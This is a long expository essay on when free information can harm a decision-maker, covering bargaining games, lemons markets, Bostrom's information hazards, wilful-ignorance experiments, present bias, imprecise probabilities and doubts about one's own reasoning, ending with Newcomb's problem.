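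People usually provide information for a purpose, and strategic ignorance can frustrate that purpose. Taneva and Wiseman describe a government agency that wants a company to provide its internet connection. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, and offers bidders a report that lets them work out which. A small company can invest in either solution before bidding, or not invest and bid high. A large company will not invest and only chooses whether to bid high or low.

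If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution. The large one then bids low, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the small company shows that it has not read the report, for instance by submitting its bid before the report comes out, everyone can see that investing blindly would be a mistake. The large company can then bid high, and each gets 2. If the small company could read the report while the large company believed that it had not, it would invest correctly against a high bid and get 3.

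The agency gets 1 if both companies read the report and 0 if the small one refuses. Taneva and Wiseman argue that the designer of such a report has to give people a reason to read it. The designer can make reading more rewarding, or make refusing less rewarding by giving the other players information that leads them to act against whoever refuses. Because the designer may change the information in these ways, the option to refuse can leave every player worse off than if they had to read the report.

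Refusing information helps a bargainer only if the refusal is visible and irrevocable. If nobody else can observe whether a player has looked, looking is always at least as good as refusing, as it is for an agent acting alone. The amount of information on offer also matters. In one of Taneva and Wiseman's examples, players would choose to learn the exact state over learning nothing, but would refuse the partial signals that a designer would otherwise like to give them.

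### When information is harmless in a game

Information cannot hurt a player whose interests are strictly opposed to her opponent's, if she alone receives it. In a two-person zero-sum game with finitely many moves, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain expected payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who receives an extra signal can still use that strategy, and its guarantee holds even if the opponent knows about the signal and reacts to it. If both players receive the signal, it can help one at the other's expense.

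The most Carla can guarantee herself in Chicken is a payoff of 1, by swerving, and she still gets 1 when Dev knows that she can see. In blind play she expects more, because Dev also wants to avoid a crash and sometimes swerves. Once he knows that she will swerve, he no longer needs to swerve himself.

Information is also harmless when players have identical payoffs and follow the plan that is jointly best. They can keep their old plan whatever they learn, so their best available plan cannot get worse. An argument about AI systems that accept being shut down relies on this result.

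Still, a shared goal does not ensure that people find the best plan. Suppose two friends cannot contact each other and usually meet at a café that both value at 5. They then learn that a café across town, which they thought might be terrible, is worth 6. They would do best to meet there, but if each is unsure whether the other will switch, they may go to different cafés and get nothing.

Good's proof also covers a player who learns in secret, but Milchtaich (2026), in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, shows how its guarantee fails when someone else acts on the same information. A judge convicts a defendant if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The probability is currently 80%, so the prosecutor, who cares only about getting a conviction, is certain to get one.

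An investigator now makes a free public announcement. He always announces "innocent" if the defendant is innocent, but if the defendant is guilty he announces "guilty" about three quarters of the time and "innocent" otherwise. The announcement is "innocent" about 40% of the time, and the probability of guilt then falls just below 50%, so the judge acquits. The free information lowers the prosecutor's chance of a conviction from 100% to about 60%. After hearing "innocent", the prosecutor would pay the investigator for a second inquiry that might change the judge's mind.

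The line in Skyrms's graph bends upward, but the prosecutor's payoff is flat except for a jump from 0 to 1 at the point where the judge changes his decision. If the probability starts at 80%, news that could move it up or down can therefore lower the prosecutor's average payoff. Milchtaich finds that a seller of information can sometimes profit from giving some away if the buyer is playing a game, but never if the buyer is solving a decision problem alone.

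How common such losses are depends on what counts as more information. Bertschinger and colleagues describe a game by a list of parameters $\theta$, including how noisy each player's signals are. Let $V(\theta)$ be a player's expected payoff at a chosen equilibrium and $f(\theta)$ the amount of information she receives. For a small change in direction $\delta\theta$, they define the value of information as

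$$\frac{\langle \nabla V, \delta\theta \rangle}{\langle \nabla f, \delta\theta \rangle},$$

which is the change in payoff per unit of added information. They prove that almost every game allows changes for which this value is negative, unless one restricts in advance which changes count. If the steepest way to increase $V$ differs from the steepest way to increase $f$, some small change raises one and lowers the other. They also work out when reducing every player's information would make them all better off.

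This is less damaging to Good's theorem than it sounds, because their measure of information is how much a signal changes a player's probabilities on average, whether or not the change is useful to her. A signal can score higher on this measure by telling her more about something unimportant and less about something that matters. Under Blackwell's stricter comparison, one signal is worse than another only if it is the other signal with noise added. The example of the two firms is therefore stronger evidence that information can be harmful, because the second firm keeps everything it knew and also learns the first firm's output.

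### Whether games are exceptions to Good's theorem

Wheeler quotes the game theorist Martin Osborne for the widely held view that a person deciding alone cannot be worse off with more information, because she can ignore it. In a game, however, she may be worse off if the other players know she has it. Osborne illustrates this with a game in which two players each get a payoff of 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows that she has learned it, the second player gets at most 1.5.

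Wheeler replies that these losses occur because one of the theorem's ordinary assumptions fails, namely that the states do not depend on what the agent does. For the second player, the first player's move is part of the state. The second player's decision to become informed changes the probability of that move, so the theorem does not apply. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits a 2009 paper by Seidenfeld with identifying this dependence between acts and states as a separate way for the theorem to fail.

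Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* supports this explanation with a third version of Osborne's game. The second player learns the state, but the first wrongly believes that she has not. Her learning therefore no longer affects the first player's move, and she gets 3. The two players still have the same conflicting interests, so the presence of another player cannot be what made the information harmful.

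Osborne and Wheeler agree about what happens in this game, and Osborne's statement includes the condition that the other players know. Wheeler's explanation covers more cases, such as the predictor who fills two boxes according to whether she expects the agent to look out of the window. She makes no move after the agent looks, but the contents of the boxes still depend on the agent's choice in the sense that matters. Osborne's rule is easier to apply because it requires checking who will know. Applying Wheeler's explanation requires finding out whether the states are independent of the decision to learn, which usually means working out how other people would respond, and so analysing the game anyway.

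Keeping the other player from reacting to what a player learns is enough to make the information harmless only if players have precise probabilities. Liu describes another game in which players represent their uncertainty by sets of probabilities and choose the act with the best worst-case expected payoff. One player prefers to know less even when the other would never find out that she had learned more, because the new information widens the range of probabilities she has to consider.

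## Knowledge that others exploit, punish or fear

When Dev knows that Carla can see, he goes straight because he can predict what she will do. People may also refuse to trade with someone who knows more than they do, threaten her to get at what she knows, blame her for not acting on it, or tell her less.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, names many harms of this kind. He defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. This is much broader than strategic ignorance, which concerns only harm to the person who would learn the fact. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus, for example, is an information hazard that can harm people who have never seen it. Bostrom's typology also covers the cases from earlier sections. He calls the loss of insurance an "unveiling hazard" and uses "commitment hazard" for the loss of the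 power to commit. He does not estimate how common or serious any of these harms are.

### Buyers who fear an informed seller

Suppose Farah has inherited a car and knows nothing about cars. The car is worth $v$ to her, where $v$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. It is worth $1.5v$ to Goran, who can repair it himself. If neither knows $v$, the car is worth 50 to her and 75 to him on average, so each expects to gain 12.5 if they trade at 62.5.

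Suppose Goran knows that Farah has found out what the car is worth. At a price $p$, she sells only if $v$ is no more than $p$. The cars she would sell at that price are worth $p/2$ to her on average, and so $0.75p$ to him. He would lose a quarter of the price on average, so he offers no positive price. Farah keeps the car and is back to an expected 50, although a sale would benefit both of them whatever the value of $v$.

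If Farah secretly knows $v$, Goran still offers 62.5. She sells if the car is worth less than that to her and otherwise keeps it, so her expected payoff is 69.5.

| Who knows the car's value | Farah's expected payoff | Goran's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Farah, and Goran knows it | 50 | 0 |
| Farah, in secret | 69.5 | −9.8 |
| Both | 62.5 | 12.5 |

This is a one-sale version of a model that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. Owners of bad cars are more eager to sell than owners of good ones, so buyers offer little, and the owners of good cars take them off the market. Bostrom calls this problem an "information asymmetry hazard". It helps explain why a new car loses so much of its value as soon as it leaves the dealership.

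The last row of the table assumes that Farah and Goran trade at $1.25v$, halfway between its value to her and its value to him. Public news would make this sale possible, although it ruined Ana and Ben's insurance. Bostrom points out that when partial information is the danger, the best response may be to provide more. Farah could show Goran a mechanic's report, if he trusts the mechanic.

If the seller can't prove what the car is worth, she has to persuade the buyer that she doesn't know either, though he needn't be certain. At a price of 62.5, he gains on average as long as he thinks the chance that she knows is below about 56%. At lower prices, they can trade until that chance reaches 80%, when the price has fallen to 50 and a seller who really is ignorant gains nothing from the sale.

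Fear of exploitation can also end a long partnership. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player may cooperate in one round so that the other will cooperate in the next. Bostrom describes how cooperation can break down if both players know how many rounds there will be. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A supplier who secretly knows she is about to close her business keeps her partner's trust until the final delivery, but if he finds out, he may stop giving her credit immediately.

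### Secrets that make their holder a target

Knowledge can be valuable enough for someone to take it by force. Suppose a shop's safe contains 1,000, and the risk of arrest is as bad for a robber as losing 200. The clerk will open the safe under threat if she can. Knowing the combination saves her trouble worth 10, but being threatened is as bad for her as losing 500.

If robbers know that an agent doesn't have the combination to a safe, they leave her alone and her payoff is 0. If they know that she has it, they threaten her and her payoff is minus 490. If she has it but they don't know, her payoff is 10.

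A robbery pays if there is more than a 20% chance that the clerk knows the safe's combination. Ignorance therefore protects her only if robbers think there is at least an 80% chance that she doesn't know it. A clerk who doesn't know the combination but can't convince robbers of this may be in more danger than one who knows it, because she can't end the threat by opening the safe. A notice saying that staff cannot open the safe may help, and a visible time lock makes the notice easier to believe.

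Bostrom calls this a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target or makes others dislike them. In one of his cases, Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, died in 1932, apparently by suicide. Officials attributed her death to appendicitis, which put the people who had found her body in grave danger. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in a supposedly unrelated trial.

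Those doctors were in danger because they could tell others what they knew, not because anyone needed to extract it from them. Schelling describes a similar case, in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that she will inform on him. If she has not seen his face, he can let her go. If he knows that she has seen it, she can promise to keep quiet, but she will have no reason to keep the promise once she is free. If she has seen it secretly, through a gap in her blindfold, he releases her and she can identify him to the police.

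The blindfold therefore helps both of them, but only if she wears it from the start, because she cannot forget her captor's face once she has seen it. If she has seen it, Schelling suggests that she could instead give him a secret to hold over her, by confessing to something she could be blackmailed for or by doing such a thing in front of him. He can then release her because he knows her secret.

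Seeming to know something can be as dangerous as knowing it. Bostrom notes that in the European witch hunts, a woman's alleged knowledge of the occult or of birth control may have made an accusation more likely. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia marked the entire intellectual class for extermination. In both cases, actual ignorance would have given a suspect little protection. Bostrom cautions that events on this scale have several causes.

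### Knowledge that brings liability or blame

A driver named Hana can earn 100 by delivering a sealed crate. The crate has a one-in-five chance of containing contraband, which the police would find on delivery. Suppose the law fines a driver 1,000 if she knew about the contraband and nothing if she didn't. Hana cares only about the money.

If she doesn't look, she delivers the crate and gets 100. If she breaks the seal to look, she has to turn the job down whenever she finds contraband, so she expects only 80. If she could look without breaking the seal, she would still deliver the crate whatever was in it and get 100.

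Unlike Farah and the clerk, Hana doesn't have to convince anyone that she doesn't know something, as long as a prosecutor has to prove that she did. This makes ignorance an easy way to escape responsibility, and the law limits it. Under the doctrine of wilful ignorance, or wilful blindness, a court can treat someone who suspected a fact and avoided confirming it as if she had known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so a one-in-five chance may not be enough. Other legal rules hold people responsible for what they should have known, so even honest ignorance is no defence if a reasonable person would have checked. A fine of more than 100 for delivering contraband in an unopened crate would give Hana a reason to open it.

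Spiekermann (2013) argues in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that people also have moral "obligations of inquiry", which require them to take reasonable opportunities to learn facts that bear on what they ought to do. Experiments suggest that many people avoid learning such facts.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. One participant, the "dictator", chose between option A, which paid her $6 and another participant $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B. In a second version, the dictator's payoffs stayed the same, but the other participant's were equally likely to be as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both. The dictator could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost.

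In this version, 44% of dictators did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Of those who clicked and found that A would cost the other person $4, only 25% chose it.

Good's theorem implies that a dictator who cares about how much each person gets should click, since the information is free and could change her choice. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people have only an "illusory preference for fairness" and use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish. Spiekermann mentions another explanation, which he proposed with Weiss, that some people may sincerely believe fairness asks less of them when they are unsure of the consequences. Also, 26% of dictators chose A when they could see everything, and people like them need no excuse for not clicking because they have no use for the information.

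*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. When participants could avoid the information, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. This drop is better evidence of excuse-making than the 40%, because it excludes people who would be selfish with or without the information.

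The behaviour also depends heavily on the experiment's design. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies that used the original game and found that 16% to 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a pooled rate of 45%. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, the rate fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to see the payoffs, and fell further when they saw them by default. Putting the decision to look and the choice of payoffs on separate screens made a large difference in one study and almost none in another. Some studies, including one in Norway, found no effect. Grossman and Hua suggest that a sizable share of the ignorance may come from inattention, and that share would be neither strategic nor wilful.

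These people may be avoiding their own blame, other people's, or both. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result with a double-blind design, meant to keep even the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. Vu and colleagues find evidence that people want to keep a good opinion of themselves. Secrecy doesn't help such a person, because she would still know what she had learned. Like someone who refuses a test for Huntington's disease, she wants to avoid the belief itself. But other people's blame matters too. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance could still protect people from it.

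People occasionally avoid information for the opposite reason. Grossman and Hua describe two studies in which some participants chose not to see the payoffs so that they would not be tempted to choose less generously. They add that this is rare and often disappears with small changes to the experiment.

### Speakers who tell an informed listener less

An investor who reads a report on a company before meeting its founder may learn less from the founder. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies conversations in which a speaker who knows the truth sends a message to a listener, who then has to act. Whitmeyer asks whether receiving free public information before the message can make the listener worse off.

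One of his examples shows that she can. Applied to the investor, the example has a founder whose project is weak with probability 1/4, middling with probability 1/4 and strong with probability 1/2. The founder knows which it is and wants the investor to take a stake, whatever its size. The investor's payoffs are as follows.

| Investor's choice | Weak project | Middling project | Strong project |
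|---|---|---|---|
| Large stake | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small stake | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| No stake | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the equilibrium that is best for the investor, founders with strong projects call them strong and those with weak projects call them modest. Eleven in 13 founders with middling projects also say "modest", and the rest say "strong". This puts just enough middling projects among those called modest to make a small stake worthwhile for the investor. Founders with weak projects get that stake without exaggerating, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The investor takes a large stake in any project called strong, and her expected payoff is 1.288.

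Now suppose a free public report comes out before the meeting. With equal chances, it lowers the probability of a weak project to 1/12 or raises it to 5/12, and the probability of a strong project changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. After a bad report, weak projects are so likely that the investor would refuse everyone who said "modest", even if every middling founder said it. Founders with weak projects would therefore start saying "strong". The best remaining equilibrium helps the investor tell strong projects from middling ones, but she most needs to tell strong from weak.

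Her expected payoff is 1.596 after a good report and 0.962 after a bad one, an average of 1.279. The free report makes her slightly worse off. If she could read it without the founder suspecting, he would speak as he did before, and her expected payoff would be about 1.353.

The loss in this example is less than 1%. It can be larger if the listener cares about the message itself, not only about what she learns from it. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the listener can earn a bonus only if the speaker picks a particular message. News that moves a probability from 50% to either 45% or 55% then lowers her expected payoff from 1 to 0.875.

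Whitmeyer also proves that the harm is impossible in many simple cases. If the listener cares only about what the message tells her, public news never hurts her when there are only two possible states, or when she has only two possible actions and talk costs the speaker nothing. For example, reading the report cannot hurt an investor who can only say yes or no and who hears only costless talk. However, these results compare the equilibria that are best for the listener, which people may not reach.

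Bostrom has no separate name for this loss. The nearest entry is his "embarrassment hazard", under which he cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates. After the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings, members seem to have voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seems to have fallen. Their reason for holding back differed from the founder's, but they too may have said less because their audience was better informed.

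### Why ignorance is hard to prove

Good's proof starts from the fact that an informed agent can always act as if it were uninformed. The same fact makes ignorance hard to prove. Farah could show that she knows about her car by predicting what a mechanic will find, but she can't show that she doesn't know, because an expert could also answer "I don't know". Questioning her can expose a lie only if she is careless.

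Some people take advantage of what others cannot check. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner, in which 701 readers of a German newspaper decided how to share either 1,000 or 3,000 euros with a stranger. When the stranger would not find out how much there was, 7.6% of those dividing 3,000 gave exactly 500, which would look like half of the smaller amount. When the stranger would find out, only 2.6% did. Few people used this deception, but even a few make an honest claim harder to believe.

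Lack of access to a fact is usually easier to prove than ignorance of it. Seals, blindfolds, time locks and blind trusts can prove lack of access when there is only one way to learn the fact and other people can watch it. Hana's unbroken seal is good evidence that she hasn't seen inside the crate, but the sender could have told her what was in it. The investor could have read the report on her phone on the way to the meeting, and no seal would show it.

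A claim of ignorance can work without proof. In a story from the online essay *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, two people have to meet to share a prize, and one announces that her radio can transmit but not receive. The other can't check this, but he can't argue with someone who never answers, so he makes the whole journey to her. He later learns that she broke the radio on purpose.

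Proof of ignorance can also backfire. If Hana asked the sender to add a second seal, it would be even clearer that she had not looked inside, but a court might take the request as a sign that she suspected what was there. Voters don't hold a blind trust against a politician in this way because they want her not to know, whereas the court wanted Hana to look.

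## Agents that cannot rely on how they will use what they learn

Information can also harm an agent when no one else is involved. Good's proof assumes that the agent's later self will want what the agent wants now and will reason in a way the agent now approves of. An agent that doubts this may prefer to keep its later self uninformed. Learning in secret doesn't help, because the later self is the one that would react badly to the information.

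### When priorities change

Ines is going to a seafood restaurant tonight. Eating shellfish would give her pleasure worth 3, but there is a 65% chance that she has an intolerance and would be ill tomorrow, which is as bad for her as losing 10. In the morning, the meal and the illness are both in the future, so she weighs them equally. In the evening, with the meal in front of her, she will give the illness only half its weight, a tendency economists call present bias.

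If she learns nothing more, in the evening she will weigh a pleasure of 3 against an expected harm of 3.25 and order something else. In the morning she is glad of this, because by her morning estimate the dish would leave her 3.5 worse off.

A free test would change the probability of an intolerance to either 50% or 80%, with equal chances.

| Probability of illness | Value of the dish, judged in the evening | Value of the dish, judged in the morning | What Ines does |
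|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (no test) | −0.25 | −3.5 | Abstains |
| 50% | 0.5 | −2 | Eats it |
| 80% | −1 | −5 | Abstains |

Half the time, the test leads her to eat a meal that she counts in the morning as a loss of 2, and otherwise it changes nothing. So in the morning the free test is worth minus 1 to her, and she should refuse it. The test harms her because it is only partly informative. If the probability that the dish is unsafe is between 30% and 60%, she will eat it in the evening even though in the morning she would rather not, and the better test result puts her in that range. A perfect test would be worth 1.05, because 35% of the time she would learn that the dish was safe and eat it.

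Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, treat such a person's successive selves as players in a game. Their consumer doesn't know how much a pleasure will harm her later, but can take as many free samples of evidence as she likes. They show that she may stop sampling at certain beliefs so that her later selves don't learn something that would tempt them. They also find that every equilibrium of this kind is better for all her selves than the one in which she learns everything. This result is stronger than the one in Ines's example, where her two selves disagree about whether she should take the imperfect test, because in the evening she would value it at plus 0.25.

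People can also stay ignorant to indulge. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of participants ignored free information about calories, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. Present bias alone does not explain this. If someone choosing a meal cares only about its pleasure and its later harm, she cannot expect knowing the calories to make her choice worse by her own present standards. The paper's model therefore adds guilt, which she can avoid by not knowing. Ignorance weakened self-control in this experiment, so the result is not evidence that people use ignorance as Ines would.

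Carrillo and Mariotti's result applies only if the consumer cannot commit to her future choices. If Ines could book a table at a restaurant that serves no shellfish, she could take the test without harm. But she would then have no use for the result, and would give up the 1.05 that a perfect test could bring her. A better arrangement would let her eat the dish only if the probability of illness were below 30%. Someone else would have to enforce it, because in the evening Ines would have a motive to underestimate the risk.

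### When information makes beliefs less precise

An agent whose goals stay the same can still choose differently after learning something, because of its decision rule. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and Jonas can bet that it shows heads. He wins 3 if it does and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the bet's expected value is 1. His friend draws a marble from a jar of black and white marbles in unknown proportions, looks at both the marble and the coin, and offers to tell him whether they match. They match if the coin shows heads and the marble is black, or if the coin shows tails and the marble is white.

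If the two match, the probability of heads equals the share of black marbles in the jar; otherwise, it equals the share of white ones.

| Marbles in the jar | Value of the bet after "match" | Value of the bet after "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| All white | −1 | 3 |
| Half of each | 1 | 1 |
| All black | 3 | −1 |

An agent with a single probability for a black marble does not expect to do worse by hearing the friend's answer. If it thinks black and white equally likely, the answer is useless. If it is certain that all the marbles are black, the answer reveals how the coin landed and raises the agent's expected payoff from 1 to 1.5.

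But Jonas has no idea what is in the jar, and he represents this by the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Before his friend speaks, his probability for heads is exactly one half, because the coin is fair whatever the jar contains. After either answer, it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. This effect is called dilation, and Jonas knows in advance that it will happen.

Suppose Jonas chooses the act whose lowest expected payoff across his probabilities is highest. If he decides without an answer, he bets and expects 1. After either answer, the bet's lowest expected payoff is minus 1, so he declines and gets 0. He would therefore pay any amount below 1 to keep his friend quiet.

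The payoffs come from a two-urn example in Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). The effect does not require complete ignorance. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, considers someone who puts the probability that Germany will win the next football World Cup anywhere between 10% and 90%. He can bet one euro at even odds that either Germany wins and a fair coin lands heads, or Germany does not win and the coin lands tails. The bet is worth exactly nothing to him, and he would not pay 50 cents to get out of it. Once he hears how the coin landed, his worst-case expected loss is 80 cents, so he pays the 50 cents.

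Bradley and Steele explain such cases by imagining the agent as a committee with one member for each probability. Any member in sole charge would be willing to hear the friend's answer, as Good's theorem implies. The member who is sure that all the marbles are black, for example, would expect 1.5. But each member knows that the committee will judge the bet by its most pessimistic member, and that after either answer some member will think the bet certain to lose. They therefore all agree that the committee should not listen.

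Some decision theorists take this as a reason to reject the rule. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, whom Neth quotes, say that Bayesian theory with a single, well-behaved probability function is the only theory they know of that never permits paying to avoid free data. If Jonas adopted it, he would have to choose a definite probability for a black marble, though he has no grounds for choosing one number over another. Bradley and Steele think there are compelling reasons to allow imprecise beliefs and would give them up only as a last resort.

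They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better according to every probability in the set. Under this rule, Jonas may either bet or decline after hearing his friend's answer. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires an agent to refuse free evidence. For each probability in the set, the later self may make the choices it recommends, and by Good's theorem those choices do at least as well as deciding now. Refusing therefore cannot be better than every choice the agent might make after learning.

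This guarantee is fairly weak. The rule never requires Jonas to refuse the answer, but it lets him refuse and even pay to do so. Bradley and Steele calculate that he may pay up to 1.5 to avoid hearing it, although the bet he wants to protect is worth only 1. They accept that the rule sometimes allows paying to avoid evidence, and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better.

### When an agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes

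An agent with precise probabilities may also refuse free information if it is averse to risk in a way that expected utility theory does not allow. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, an agent values an act by starting from its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability, so a one-in-two chance of an improvement gets a weight of one quarter. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives this agent a choice between two lotteries.

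| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The value of the first lottery is

$$0 + 1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 \approx 0.28,$$

and the value of the second is

$$-1 + 1 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 + 4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.14.$$

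The agent therefore chooses the first lottery. Now suppose it can find out for free whether state 3 is true. Both lotteries pay nothing in state 3. If the agent learns that state 3 is false, the probability of winning 4 in the second lottery doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and its weight quadruples from 1/9 to 4/9. The second lottery is now worth 1.22 and the first 1.11, so the agent switches to the second.

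Finding out about state 3 therefore amounts to choosing the second lottery, which the agent initially values half as much as the first. An agent that maximizes expected utility would have chosen the second lottery anyway and would have no reason to avoid the information.

Ye attributes the general explanation to Peter Wakker. The two lotteries pay the same in state 3, so under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the agent's preference between them should not depend on that state. If ruling out such a state reverses the agent's preference, learning that the state did not occur will lead it to make a choice it now thinks is worse.

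Real people may refuse information for this reason. In *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, Kinney and Bright use risk aversion to help explain why members of dominant social groups may not know how dominant they are, even when they could freely find out. Neth reports that this explanation has been controversial.

### Following the original plan

Ye's agent and Jonas could both avoid these losses by deciding in advance what to do after each possible piece of news, and then doing it. Jonas could plan to bet whatever his friend tells him. That plan is worth 1 whatever is in the jar, so he would lose nothing by listening. Ye's agent could plan to keep the first lottery even if it learns that state 3 is false.

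Ye argues that this rescues much of Good's principle. An agent that gathers evidence can still follow any plan it could have followed without the evidence, and can also choose plans that depend on what it finds. More evidence is therefore always at least as good as less for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best at the start. This holds for Buchak's theory as well as for expected utility. The argument also covers the bets that Ahmed and Salow built on the unmarked clock, an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which the agent cannot tell exactly which evidence it has received.

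The difficulty comes when the agent has to carry out the plan. After hearing "match", Jonas has to accept a bet that his own rule now ranks below doing nothing. Ye's agent has to keep the first lottery because of how it once weighed a state it now knows to be false. Both would abandon their plans if they chose again at that point.

Bradley and Steele think an agent should treat its future choices as facts to predict. They compare such an agent to Odysseus, who would most have liked to stay untied, hear the Sirens and remain aboard his ship. He knew that if he were untied he would jump into the sea, even if he planned not to, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. An agent that cannot count on following its plan therefore needs something to bind it, as Ines does, or it should refuse the information.

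### When the agent may reason badly

Ye's principle applies only to agents that are certain they will follow their plans. Neth argues that nobody should be certain even that they will update correctly. The agent in his argument has precise probabilities and maximizes expected utility, but thinks it might fail to conditionalize.

Neth imagines a bettor who knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on either side for the second toss, winning 1 if right and losing 2 if wrong, or stay out. Staying out is best, since either bet loses half a unit on average. Someone then offers to tell her how the first toss landed. If she updates correctly, she will ignore the result and still stay out.

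But she thinks there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then bet, so the free information is worth $-\varepsilon/2$ to her.

That example has a weakness, because the information would be useless even to a perfect reasoner. Neth's next example fixes this. The coin now has an unknown bias, and if the first toss lands heads, the bettor should be two-thirds confident that the second will too. She can make a small bet on the second toss that wins or loses 1, or a wild one that wins 2 or loses 10. If she doesn't see the first toss, she can expect to gain no more than 0. If she sees it and updates correctly, she makes the small bet on the side that came up and expects to gain 1/3.

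If she overreacts, she makes the wild bet, which by her present reckoning loses 2 on average. Neth has her overreact by becoming 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets look equally good, so the example needs a slightly higher figure. The value of seeing the first toss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative if she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than 1/7.

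Neth gives several reasons why a rational agent should have such doubts. Whether someone will conditionalize is a fact about the future that a stroke or a drug could change. Psychologists have found that people commonly make errors like the bettor's, and she has no special reason to think herself immune. If she gave such errors a probability of zero and then conditionalized, no evidence could persuade her that she was prone to them. Someone could also be confident that she will reason well later but unsure whether conditionalization is the right way to update.

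He then proves that if an agent has any doubt of this kind, however small, there is some choice before which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that payoffs can be any size and that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is really best. He also shows that, under the second assumption, such doubts never make information more valuable.

The theorem does not imply that such choices are common. If using the information correctly would gain $g$ and misusing it would lose $l$, an agent should refuse it only if the chance of misuse is greater than $g/(g+l)$. An agent that puts this chance at one in a thousand should refuse only if the loss from misuse would be more than 999 times the gain from correct use. Neth's argument is therefore strongest when people know they often make a particular mistake and the information would help them only a little.

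A teacher who knows that George got an A on his first paper may give this too much weight when she marks his second, so she may do better to grade blind. Brown and Walasek's *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice* likewise lists keeping known biases out of decisions as one reason people may ignore information. Neth also suggests that a patient may refuse a blood test for fear of seeing a trend in harmless fluctuations and asking for unnecessary treatment, and that an investor may choose not to check her shares every day in case she overreacts to small changes.

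Neth acknowledges rival explanations. Brown and Walasek describe a model in which investors prefer to get news in infrequent bundles because they dislike disappointment. Offering daily reports to investors who cannot trade for a year could help tell the two explanations apart. Investors who only feared trading badly would have no reason to refuse the reports, but those who disliked disappointment still would.

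Neth's bettor would benefit from binding herself in advance. Planning alone does not help, because she already plans to conditionalize and doubts that she will succeed. If she left instructions with a bookmaker to make the small bet on whichever side came up first, she could expect the full 1/3, while refusing to look gets her nothing. Such instructions are easy to write when there are two possible results and one simple response to each. A doctor about to read a patient's file could not write instructions for everything it might contain, and rigid rules would stop her from responding to something she had not foreseen.

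A defender of Good's principle could insist that a fully rational agent is certain to update correctly. The bettor's possible mistake would then be a failure of rationality, so it would not count against a theorem about rational agents. Neth replies that the failure would be her later self's, and that she is perfectly rational now to allow for it. He seems right, since certainty would restore the theorem only by requiring her to ignore good evidence about herself. Neth adds that any physical agent can malfunction, including an AI system, and that one model of how to make AI systems defer to humans relies on information never having negative value.

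## Facts that defeat an agent whose choices are predicted

An agent that trusts itself to reason well can still be worse off for learning a fact if someone has predicted its choice. The predictor may have acted before the agent learns the fact, so the agent has no threat to deter and nobody to persuade. But a good predictor has already taken into account what the agent will choose once informed.

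### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whichever the agent chooses, there is a 99% chance that she predicted it.

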